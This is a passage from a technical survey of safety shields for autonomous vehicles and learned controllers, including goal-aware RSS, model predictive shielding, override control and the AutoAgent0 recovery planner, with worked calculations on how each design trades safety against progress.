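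The guard depends on a central record of every vehicle's position and route. It also assumes that stopped vehicles eventually start again, so the proof of progress does not cover permanent breakdowns.

### Supervisors for learned controllers

Anand and colleagues trace shielding partly back to supervisory control. Work that applies this theory directly to learning is recent. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (2022) describes itself as, to its authors' knowledge, the first to connect the two fields. It expresses rules as permitted sequences of actions, because a rule about order is often easier to state than a complete list of unsafe states. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for State Avoidance in Discrete Event Systems* (2025) still calls the combination "nascent".

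Designing a supervisor usually requires a complete model of the plant, which is a problem for a robot in unfamiliar surroundings. *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2026) examines when observed behaviour is enough to design a nonblocking supervisor without such a model. For traffic, recorded drives would have to show both the dangerous events and the ways a stopped car gets moving again.

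### Safety trips and false alarms

Chemical plants usually have a separate safety system with its own sensors, computer and valves. It shuts the process down, or trips it, when a measurement such as pressure crosses a limit. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, divide these systems' failures into two main types: failing to act when needed and acting when not needed. Engineers call the second type a spurious trip.

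A spurious trip can be dangerous as well as expensive. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) lists lost production, stress on equipment and hazards while the plant is being restored as consequences. The merging car has a similar problem, because after an unnecessary stop it needs a longer gap than before.

*Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* explains that fail-safe design can make needless shutdowns, called spurious trips, more likely. If a valve closes whenever it loses power, for example, every power fault stops the process. The paper therefore treats the spurious trip rate as something to calculate during design. But the international standard IEC 61508 classes failures that cause spurious trips as "safe", so engineers may neglect to set a limit for them.

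One way to reduce both kinds of failure is to let several sensors vote. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real hazard and a 1% chance of giving a false alarm in any one check, and that the sensors fail independently:

| The system trips if | Missed hazards | False trips per check |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor gives an alarm | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors gives an alarm | 0.01% | 1.99% |
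| Both of two sensors give an alarm | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three sensors give an alarm | 0.03% | 0.03% |

*Spurious activation and operational integrity evaluation of redundant safety instrumented systems* compares voting arrangements in this way to find those that do well on both measures.

A car would need much lower rates than these. If a shield made ten independent checks per second, a false-trip rate of 0.03% would stop the car about every five and a half minutes. Voting also helps less when the same fog blinds all the sensors, and it can't prevent stops caused by a pessimistic traffic model, because then every component is working correctly. To limit needless stops, a developer would have to count these as well as the stops caused by faults.

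### Override control and smooth return

A plant can often avoid a trip by correcting the process earlier and more gently. AIChE's *Override Control* defines override control as two controllers sharing one valve or motor, with the second taking over when conditions become abnormal. Instrumentation Tools' *Override Control Functions* describes a pump that must not run dry. A controller slows the pump when the liquid level falls too low, and a separate switch stops it if the level falls further. The controller has to act at a higher liquid level than the switch, or the pump would stop before slowing down could help.

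The part that chooses between the controllers can be as simple as a low selector, which the textbook chapter *Limit, Selector, and Override Controls* explains. It passes on the smaller of two signals. If the planner requests 10 m/s and a distance controller permits 7 m/s, the car receives 7 m/s. When the permitted speed rises past 10 m/s, the planner's request takes effect again. The two signals are equal at that moment, so the command doesn't jump. The barrier-function shield for the car driving at a wall is also a low selector, because it passes on the smaller of the planner's acceleration and the permitted maximum.

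Control returns smoothly only if the waiting controller's internal state has been kept up to date. Many controllers add up the error over time and respond to the total. Suppose a shield holds a car still for 20 seconds while its speed controller aims for 10 m/s. The total reaches 200 m, and with a gain of 0.05 per second squared, the controller requests an extra 10 m/s². When the shield releases the car, it accelerates as hard as it can and overshoots the target speed. Engineers call this integral windup. They prevent it by pausing the sum or by continually adjusting it to match the command the car is executing. A learned planner that uses its own past commands as input could have a similar problem, unless it receives the commands the car executed instead.

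Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad (2020), in *Systematic design of active constraint switching using selectors*, note that industry has used selectors for decades but designed them largely by intuition and experience. A selector that outputs the smaller of two signals also cannot free a trapped car, because its output stays at zero as long as the permitted speed does.

### What carries over to road traffic

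Stopping usually puts a plant in a safe state, and the operators can then take their time restarting it, but a car that stops in a traffic lane obstructs everyone behind it. Plant engineers can also list the events that matter because they chose the machines, whereas events that nobody listed keep occurring on city streets.

For the merging car, the result depends on that list. If the model includes the event "a driver opens a long gap", a nonblocking supervisor may let the car roll up to the barrier and stop, because such a gap could still appear. If the model omits the event and the existing gaps are too short, the loop deletes every state in the entry lane, just as the earlier search found no shield that keeps the goal reachable. Neither model accounts for how likely a driver is to make room.

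These methods fit best where one company controls every vehicle, as in a robotaxi depot. The company could reserve space for its cars and refuse any move that would leave them waiting for one another in a circle. On public streets, if the cars' shields could rely on the reservations, it could do the same for conflicts among its own cars, such as when two meet at a narrow passage. But other drivers can take the space that the system has kept free. A robotaxi that waits outside a junction until its exit is clear may keep waiting as other cars fill that exit one after another.

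## Shield designs that guarantee progress

A nonblocking supervisor keeps the goal reachable, but the car may never get there. Other designs build the goal into the shield, so an intervention can move the car towards its destination instead of only stopping it. Some of these designs come with proofs of progress, but every proof has to assume something about other drivers.

### Goal-aware RSS

In ordinary RSS, the proper response only has to avoid a collision. Hasuo notes that it typically continues until the car stops, wherever that is. In goal-aware RSS, each rule also requires the car to reach a stated goal if the rule's condition holds when the response begins.

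The main example is an emergency stop on the shoulder of a road, which Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, set out stage by stage. The car is in lane 1 and has to stop at a marked place on the shoulder, which is lane 3. There is one vehicle ahead of it in lane 1, and there are two vehicles in lane 2. A car that only keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead may stay trapped in lane 1. To merge between the two vehicles in lane 2, the car goes through four stages:

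| Stage | Subgoal | Response | Condition that must hold throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare to merge | Match the speed of the front vehicle in lane 2, with the RSS distance to both vehicles there | Accelerate, cruise or brake, as needed | RSS distance behind the vehicle in lane 1 |
| 2. Enter lane 2 | Be fully in lane 2 | Cruise, then brake comfortably | RSS distance behind the vehicles ahead in both lanes |
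| 3. Enter the shoulder | Be fully on the shoulder | Cruise, then brake comfortably | RSS distance behind the vehicle ahead in lane 2 |
| 4. Stop | Stand still at the marked place | Cruise, then brake comfortably | Limits on speed and acceleration |

The engineers compute the starting conditions backwards. Let *G*ᵢ be the subgoal of stage *i* and *P*ᵢ the condition under which its response may begin. *P*ᵢ has to ensure that the response keeps the car safe and ends in a state where

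*G*ᵢ and *P*ᵢ₊₁ both hold.

The last stage has no successor, so the calculation starts there. A car at speed *v* with comfortable braking *c* must be at least *v*²/(2*c*) from the marked place to stop there. At 10 m/s and 4 m/s², that is 12.5 m. If the car is 60 m away, it cruises for 4.75 seconds and then brakes for 2.5 seconds. The condition for stage 3 includes the same braking distance, and also requires the car to be no faster than the vehicle ahead in lane 2 and at least the RSS distance behind it. Working backwards through the earlier stages gives a condition that the shield can check while the car is still in lane 1.

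Working forwards could lead the car into a dead end. For example, it might accelerate in lane 1 to get ahead of the rear vehicle in lane 2 and then be going too fast to stop at the marked place.

### The same calculation for the merging car

Suppose the gaps on the main road are 20 m long instead of 15 m, and the shield needs no response time. At 10 m/s, RSS with comfortable braking of 4 m/s² and emergency braking of 8 m/s² then requires 6.25 m on each side of the car. Adding the car's 5 m length gives 17.5 m, so the car fits if its center is within 1.25 m of the middle of the gap.

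The last stage, the lane change, needs 30 m of entry lane if it takes 3 seconds. The stage before it brings the car alongside a gap. A car that is level with another vehicle has to drop back by at least 11.25 m, which it can do by slowing to 8 m/s for a few seconds and then speeding up again. With braking of 4 m/s² and acceleration of 2 m/s², this takes about 6.4 seconds and uses 52.5 m of the entry lane. The car must therefore start dropping back at least 82.5 m before the barrier.

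This approach deals with the stall described earlier, in which a barrier-function shield held the car beside another vehicle until the lane ended. To meet the subgoal "be alongside a gap", the car must change its speed, and the backward calculation gives the latest point at which it can start doing so.

In the original scene the gaps are only 15 m, but the car needs 17.5 m even with a response time of zero. The condition for the lane change therefore never holds, and neither does any condition computed from it. This result is correct, since the car cannot count on merging, but it leaves the car on the entry lane.

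### Proofs and simulations of goal-aware RSS

Every driving scenario needs its own derivation. For the pull-over scenario, people applied the program logic's rules by hand and used Mathematica for the algebra. Kobayashi and colleagues then modelled the final stage in Event-B in three refinement steps, starting with the car's position and speed and ending with the timing of the backup's cruising and braking.

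The switching condition, derived during the proof, leaves the planner in control only if the car could accelerate fully for two more control cycles and still meet the stopping condition. With 0.1-second cycles and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², a car at 10 m/s would switch to the backup 15.6 m from the marked place, about 3 m farther back than the braking distance alone requires.

Eberhart and colleagues put goal-aware RSS between the planner and ordinary RSS. If the planner is about to violate the goal-aware condition, the goal-aware response takes over. If another vehicle changes speed, ordinary RSS takes over and temporarily gives up the goal. Their proof of arrival covers only traffic at constant speed, so the switching condition requires the other vehicles' accelerations to be exactly zero. Real speeds vary slightly all the time and sensors add noise, so a version for the road would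 need a tolerance and a proof that covers it.

The simulations used a research prototype planner from Mazda that compares many candidate paths. There were no collisions, and the car reached the marked place in every setting where the other vehicles did not brake.

They also describe two successful runs in which the front vehicle in lane 2 did brake. In the first, it braked for half a second, and the car interrupted its manoeuvre, then resumed it and merged between the two vehicles. In the second, it braked for two seconds, which made that merge unsafe, so the car merged behind both vehicles. These runs show that the car can return to its goal after an interruption, but they do not show how often it succeeds when traffic brakes.

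### A recovery chosen for its long-term value

Goal-aware RSS requires engineers to write a response for each scenario. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead uses a program to search for a useful recovery during the drive. As in Bastani's original method, the shield accepts the planner's action if the backup manoeuvre would still work afterwards. But if the check fails, a second, local planner looks for a safe sequence of actions that also serves the task before the shield resorts to the backup.

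The local planner looks only *n* steps ahead, which may be too short to see the goal. It therefore adds an estimate of everything that comes later, which it takes from the learned planner. With *r*ᵢ as the reward at step *i*, γ as a discount factor between 0 and 1, and *V* as the estimated value of the final state, it chooses the sequence that maximises

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹*r*ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ*V*.

The car carries out an action from this search only if the backup would still work afterwards. If the search finds no such action, the car uses the backup. The planner also learns from these recoveries during training.

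The paper proves a bound on what it calls recovery regret, the reward lost because the recovery is not the best one available. The bound shrinks exponentially as the local planner looks further ahead. This is because, if the estimate *V* is wrong by at most ε, an *n*-step search chooses a sequence at most 2γⁿε worse than the best safe one. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 10, the loss is at most 11.8 for a 5-step search and 2.4 for a 20-step search. This calculation assumes that the model is accurate and that the search finds the best sequence, which a planner with limited time can only approximate.

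In simulated benchmarks, the trained planners rarely needed the shield and earned higher rewards than several earlier methods. Higher rewards do not guarantee that the car will arrive, however, because the regret bound compares the chosen recovery only with other safe recoveries. If the best of these is to wait, a car that waits forever has zero regret. The method also still requires the backup to be available after every step, so it does not help a car whose backup is to brake at the junction with the six-second gap.

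### Shields that remember and forbid loops

The shields described so far use only the present state, so they cannot detect when a car keeps returning to the same place. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes shields with a memory, which can enforce rules about past behaviour. One such rule, loop avoidance, might forbid a robot moving among obstacles from returning to a recently visited position.

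Adding rules can leave the robot with no permitted action. The method therefore includes a test for realizability. Let *m* be the shield's memory and let *A*(*x*, *m*, *u*) mean that action *u* obeys all the rules in state *x*. The shield is realizable if

for every *x* and *m*, there is a *u* for which *A*(*x*, *m*, *u*) holds.

The paper proves that engineers can verify this in advance, even for shields with memory and continuous movements. For example, a robot that drives into a dead end three cells deep cannot turn back if the shield forbids it to re-enter any of the last three cells. Engineers would find this case by running the test before the robot is in use, and could then shorten the memory or allow the robot to reverse out of dead ends.

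A realizability guarantee, such as the proof that Alshiekh and colleagues' shields always allow at least one action, covers only the next action. It doesn't ensure that the robot will reach its destination. A shield that blocks the last ten cells the robot visited still lets it circle a twelve-cell loop indefinitely. If the shield blocked every visited cell, a robot in a closed space could eventually run out of new ones.

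Standing still is also a problem for the rule, because it is the shortest possible loop. Forbidding it would leave the car with no permitted action at a red light, while exempting it could let the car wait forever. Engineers could forbid waiting only when another safe action has been available for, say, 10 seconds. This would get a needlessly waiting car moving, but it would not help at the crossing without visible gaps, where standing still is the only safe action.

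The experiments covered robot navigation and a simulated environment with several moving agents. The shields enforced the rules without lowering the success rate. This is good evidence that an agent can follow the rules and still reach its goal in those tasks, but neither task resembles merging into a busy lane.

### A recovery planner for rejected proposals

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that tries to get a car moving again when its shield rejects every trajectory the learned planner proposes. A separate program detects what is around the car, and a verifier scores each proposed trajectory. If none scores well enough, a vision-language model, which can interpret images and answer in text, selects a recovery manoeuvre from a library of 15. These include waiting, creeping forward, reversing, changing lanes and driving round an obstacle. Ordinary software works out the exact trajectory,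 and the verifier checks it. If the trajectory fails, the model receives the reason and can choose another manoeuvre. If no attempt succeeds, the car brakes.

The verifier's score combines safety with progress:

score = *N* · *D* · *K* · (5*T* + 5*E* + 2*L*)/12.

*N* is 0 if the verifier predicts a collision, *D* depends on whether the trajectory ends on a drivable surface, and *K* is 0 if the trajectory brings the car too close to a pedestrian. *T* measures the time to collision, *E* measures progress along the route, and *L* measures whether the car ends near the middle of a lane. The verifier accepts trajectories that score at least 0.43.

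A trajectory in which the car remains stationary has *E* = 0. If everything else is perfect, it scores 7/12, or 0.58, and passes. A planner could therefore propose standing still indefinitely if the score were the only check, so the system has separate checks for a persistent blockage.

By the same arithmetic, a trajectory that fails the time-to-collision test with another vehicle can also score 0.58, as long as the verifier predicts no actual collision in the period it checks. *AutoAgent0* therefore does not claim that an accepted trajectory is free of collisions for its whole length, and the system has no proof of safety or progress.

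Its simulation results are nevertheless useful, because they separate the effect of blocking unsafe trajectories from the effect of finding new ones. The following figures come from Fail2Drive, with 200 routes and a learned planner called SparseDriveV2. A route counts as successful if the car finishes without a collision, a time-out or any but the mildest infractions:

| Setup | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
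|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Verifier added, car brakes after a rejection | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| Improved perception also added | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Recovery manoeuvres also added | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The verifier alone prevented most collisions but slightly reduced the number of successful routes, as expected of a shield that can only brake. Recovery manoeuvres raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points but nearly tripled the collisions compared with braking, though the car was still much safer than with the planner alone. Perception errors explain some of the remaining failures, since the success rate rose to 90.3% when the simulator supplied perfect scene information.

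When the system chose manoeuvres from its library at random, 73.0% of routes succeeded, slightly fewer than with braking. Selection by the vision-language model raised this to 77.0%. The full system, which also adjusts each manoeuvre and gives the model the reason an attempt failed, reached 83.4%. In one run, the car failed to get round a blocking vehicle on the right, reversed, and then succeeded with the same manoeuvre. A shield that considered only immediate progress would have rejected the reversing step.

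On 160 of the routes, the researchers compared the system with other wrappers around the same planner. An RSS wrapper lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6%, and one that optimised the car's speed lowered it to 48.8%, while the full system raised it to 83.8%. In one example, the speed optimiser braked for an obstacle and then stalled until time ran out. However, these wrappers could replace the planner's trajectory only if their own had a higher score, so the car could follow an unsafe trajectory even when a wrapper proposed braking. A real RSS shield would override the planner regardless of score, so the comparison may underestimate how safe such a shield is.

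Another reason for caution is that the simulator paused during each recovery request, which typically took about 4.2 seconds. A real car moving at 10 m/s would travel about 42 m in that time unless another program braked it.

### Setting the threshold for intervention

The researchers also varied the verifier's threshold on 34 routes:

| Score required | Successful routes | Collisions per route | Routes that timed out |
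|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.6% | 0.176 | 4 |
| 0.43 | 88.2% | 0.059 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 76.5% | 0.029 | 8 |
| 0.84 | 64.7% | 0.000 | 12 |

The strictest setting eliminated collisions, but more than a third of the routes timed out. The most lenient setting also did worse than the middle one, partly because a route with a collision cannot succeed. The sample is small, and the best value could differ elsewhere, but the results match the trade-off between safety and progress expected from the earlier arguments about conservatism.

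### Returning control to the planner

Eberhart and colleagues use two margins to keep a car near the limit from switching back and forth between the planner and the backup. The backup takes over when the actual distance falls to *R* + ε, where *R* is the required distance, and returns control only when the distance exceeds *R* + ε′, where ε′ is larger than ε. With margins of 1 m and 3 m and a required distance of 15.7 m, the backup would take over at 16.7 m and return control to the planner above 18.7 m.

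The larger margin makes a car more likely to get trapped behind a broken-down van, as described earlier. Under the illustrative RSS parameters, a stationary car's planner would regain control only if the car were more than 3.66 m from the van, instead of 0.66 m, so a car that stopped 2 m behind it would stay there. The shield could prevent this by letting a stationary car carry out any command that increases its distance from the obstacle, provided that the rest of its path is clear.

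Two margins don't rule out endless switching, so Eberhart and colleagues add limits. One method limits the number of interventions. If the limit is three, the planner regains control after each of the first three interventions but not after the fourth. The other method sets a minimum time for each intervention and a time limit for the whole manoeuvre. Once the manoeuvre has exceeded that limit, the planner doesn't regain control after the next intervention.

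The manoeuvre then provably ends, but the car may not reach its goal. If the final intervention uses ordinary RSS, the car brakes to a stop and stays there, so the limit replaces a livelock with a deadlock.

The outcome of a final intervention therefore depends on the stopping place. If the backup is the goal-aware response, the car ends up on the shoulder, as long as the other vehicles keep their speed. The merging car has no shoulder, but it can choose where in the entry lane to stop. To merge from rest, it needs 25 m to reach 10 m/s and 30 m for the lane change, so it should stop at least 55 m before the barrier. (The earlier figure of about 31 m allowed for acceleration and an emergency stop, but not for the lane change.)

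To brake comfortably, the car would have to start slowing 67.5 m before the barrier. That is 15 m beyond the last point where it could have started dropping back to a gap, so the shield has about 1.5 seconds to decide. From the stopping place, the car can set off when a long enough gap is 25 m behind it, because the gap will draw level just as the car reaches the speed of the traffic. Stopping there leaves the cars waiting behind less room to queue.

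Resuming normal driving does not guarantee that the car will reach its destination either. *AutoAgent0* counts a recovery as successful if the planner then drives normally for five seconds. By this measure, 67.4% of recoveries succeeded with one vision-language model and 71.0% with another, but the share of successful routes was 83.4% with both. A car can recover from one blockage and then collide or get stuck again.

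### A driver who never yields

A shield can be "deadlock-free" even if the car never moves, because deadlock, as defined at the beginning, requires that a safe way forward exist. Suppose the drivers on the main road keep their 15 m gaps and never make room, and the merging car's shield rejects every gap as too short. If there is no safe way forward, the car can wait in the entry lane indefinitely without being in deadlock.

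No shield can guarantee both safety and that the car will reach its destination if other drivers can close every gap, so any proof of progress must assume that they won't.

The designs respond differently to stubborn drivers:

- Goal-aware RSS does not need anyone to yield. Drivers who hold a constant speed satisfy its assumption, and the car merges if a gap is long enough. The guarantee of reaching the goal lapses if a driver speeds up to close the gap.
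- Dynamic model predictive shielding looks for the best safe recovery, which in this scene may be to wait in the entry lane. Its bound on lost reward still holds.
- A shield that forbids loops has to exempt waiting, because waiting is the only safe action left.
- The recovery library in *AutoAgent0* includes lane changes at 0.5 to 2 m/s. In front of a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s, the verifier would probably predict a collision and reject them. The library's faster manoeuvre borrows the next lane to pass an obstacle and then returns, so it doesn't complete a merge.

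A claim would be more informative than "deadlock-free" if it stated the assumption it depends on and a deadline. For example, a developer might promise that the car will merge within 60 seconds if a gap of at least 20 m comes past every 30 seconds and the drivers around it hold their speed. Testers could then check how often real traffic meets this condition and whether the car merges in time when it does.

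### Comparison of the designs

The following table also includes designs from earlier sections. None of the evidence for progress comes from public roads, since Pek and Althoff's tests with a real car concerned safety.

| Design | What it removes | Assumption it needs | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shields and supervisors that keep the goal reachable | Dead ends | A complete model, and a planner that eventually takes the open route | Proof, simulation | The number of states grows with every vehicle |
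| Later switch to the backup (gatekeeper) | Stops caused by checking one step at a time | The gap lasts as forecast | Proof of safety, simulation | The car cannot safely stop during part of the manoeuvre |
| Goal-aware RSS | Starting a manoeuvre too late to finish it | Other vehicles hold their speed | Proof, simulation | A separate derivation for every scenario |
| Dynamic model predictive shielding | Stops caused by a backup that ignores the goal | An accurate model and a good estimate of long-term value | Proof of bounded loss, simulation | More computing at each intervention |
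| Shields that forbid loops | Short loops | A permitted action always exists | Proof that an action exists, simulation | May forbid a useful return, and must exempt necessary waiting |
| Recovery planner (*AutoAgent0*) | Stalls after the verifier rejects every proposal | Correct perception and a suitable manoeuvre in the library | Simulation | More collisions than braking, and seconds of delay |
| Remedies for stall points | Standstill behind a fixed obstacle | A map of the obstacle, or a planner that engineers can adjust | Proof for simple vehicles, simulation | Detours or retraining |
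| Learned reachable sets | Freezing caused by worst-case predictions | Drivers continue to behave as observed | Simulation, small robot cars | Weaker protection against sudden changes |
| Tie-breaking between vehicles | Mutual waiting | All vehicles accept the same order | Proof for some methods, simulation, small robots | Often needs communication or shared software |
| Guard for a whole fleet | Vehicles waiting in a circle | Central control, and stopped vehicles start again | Proof, simulation | Limits how many vehicles may enter a road segment |
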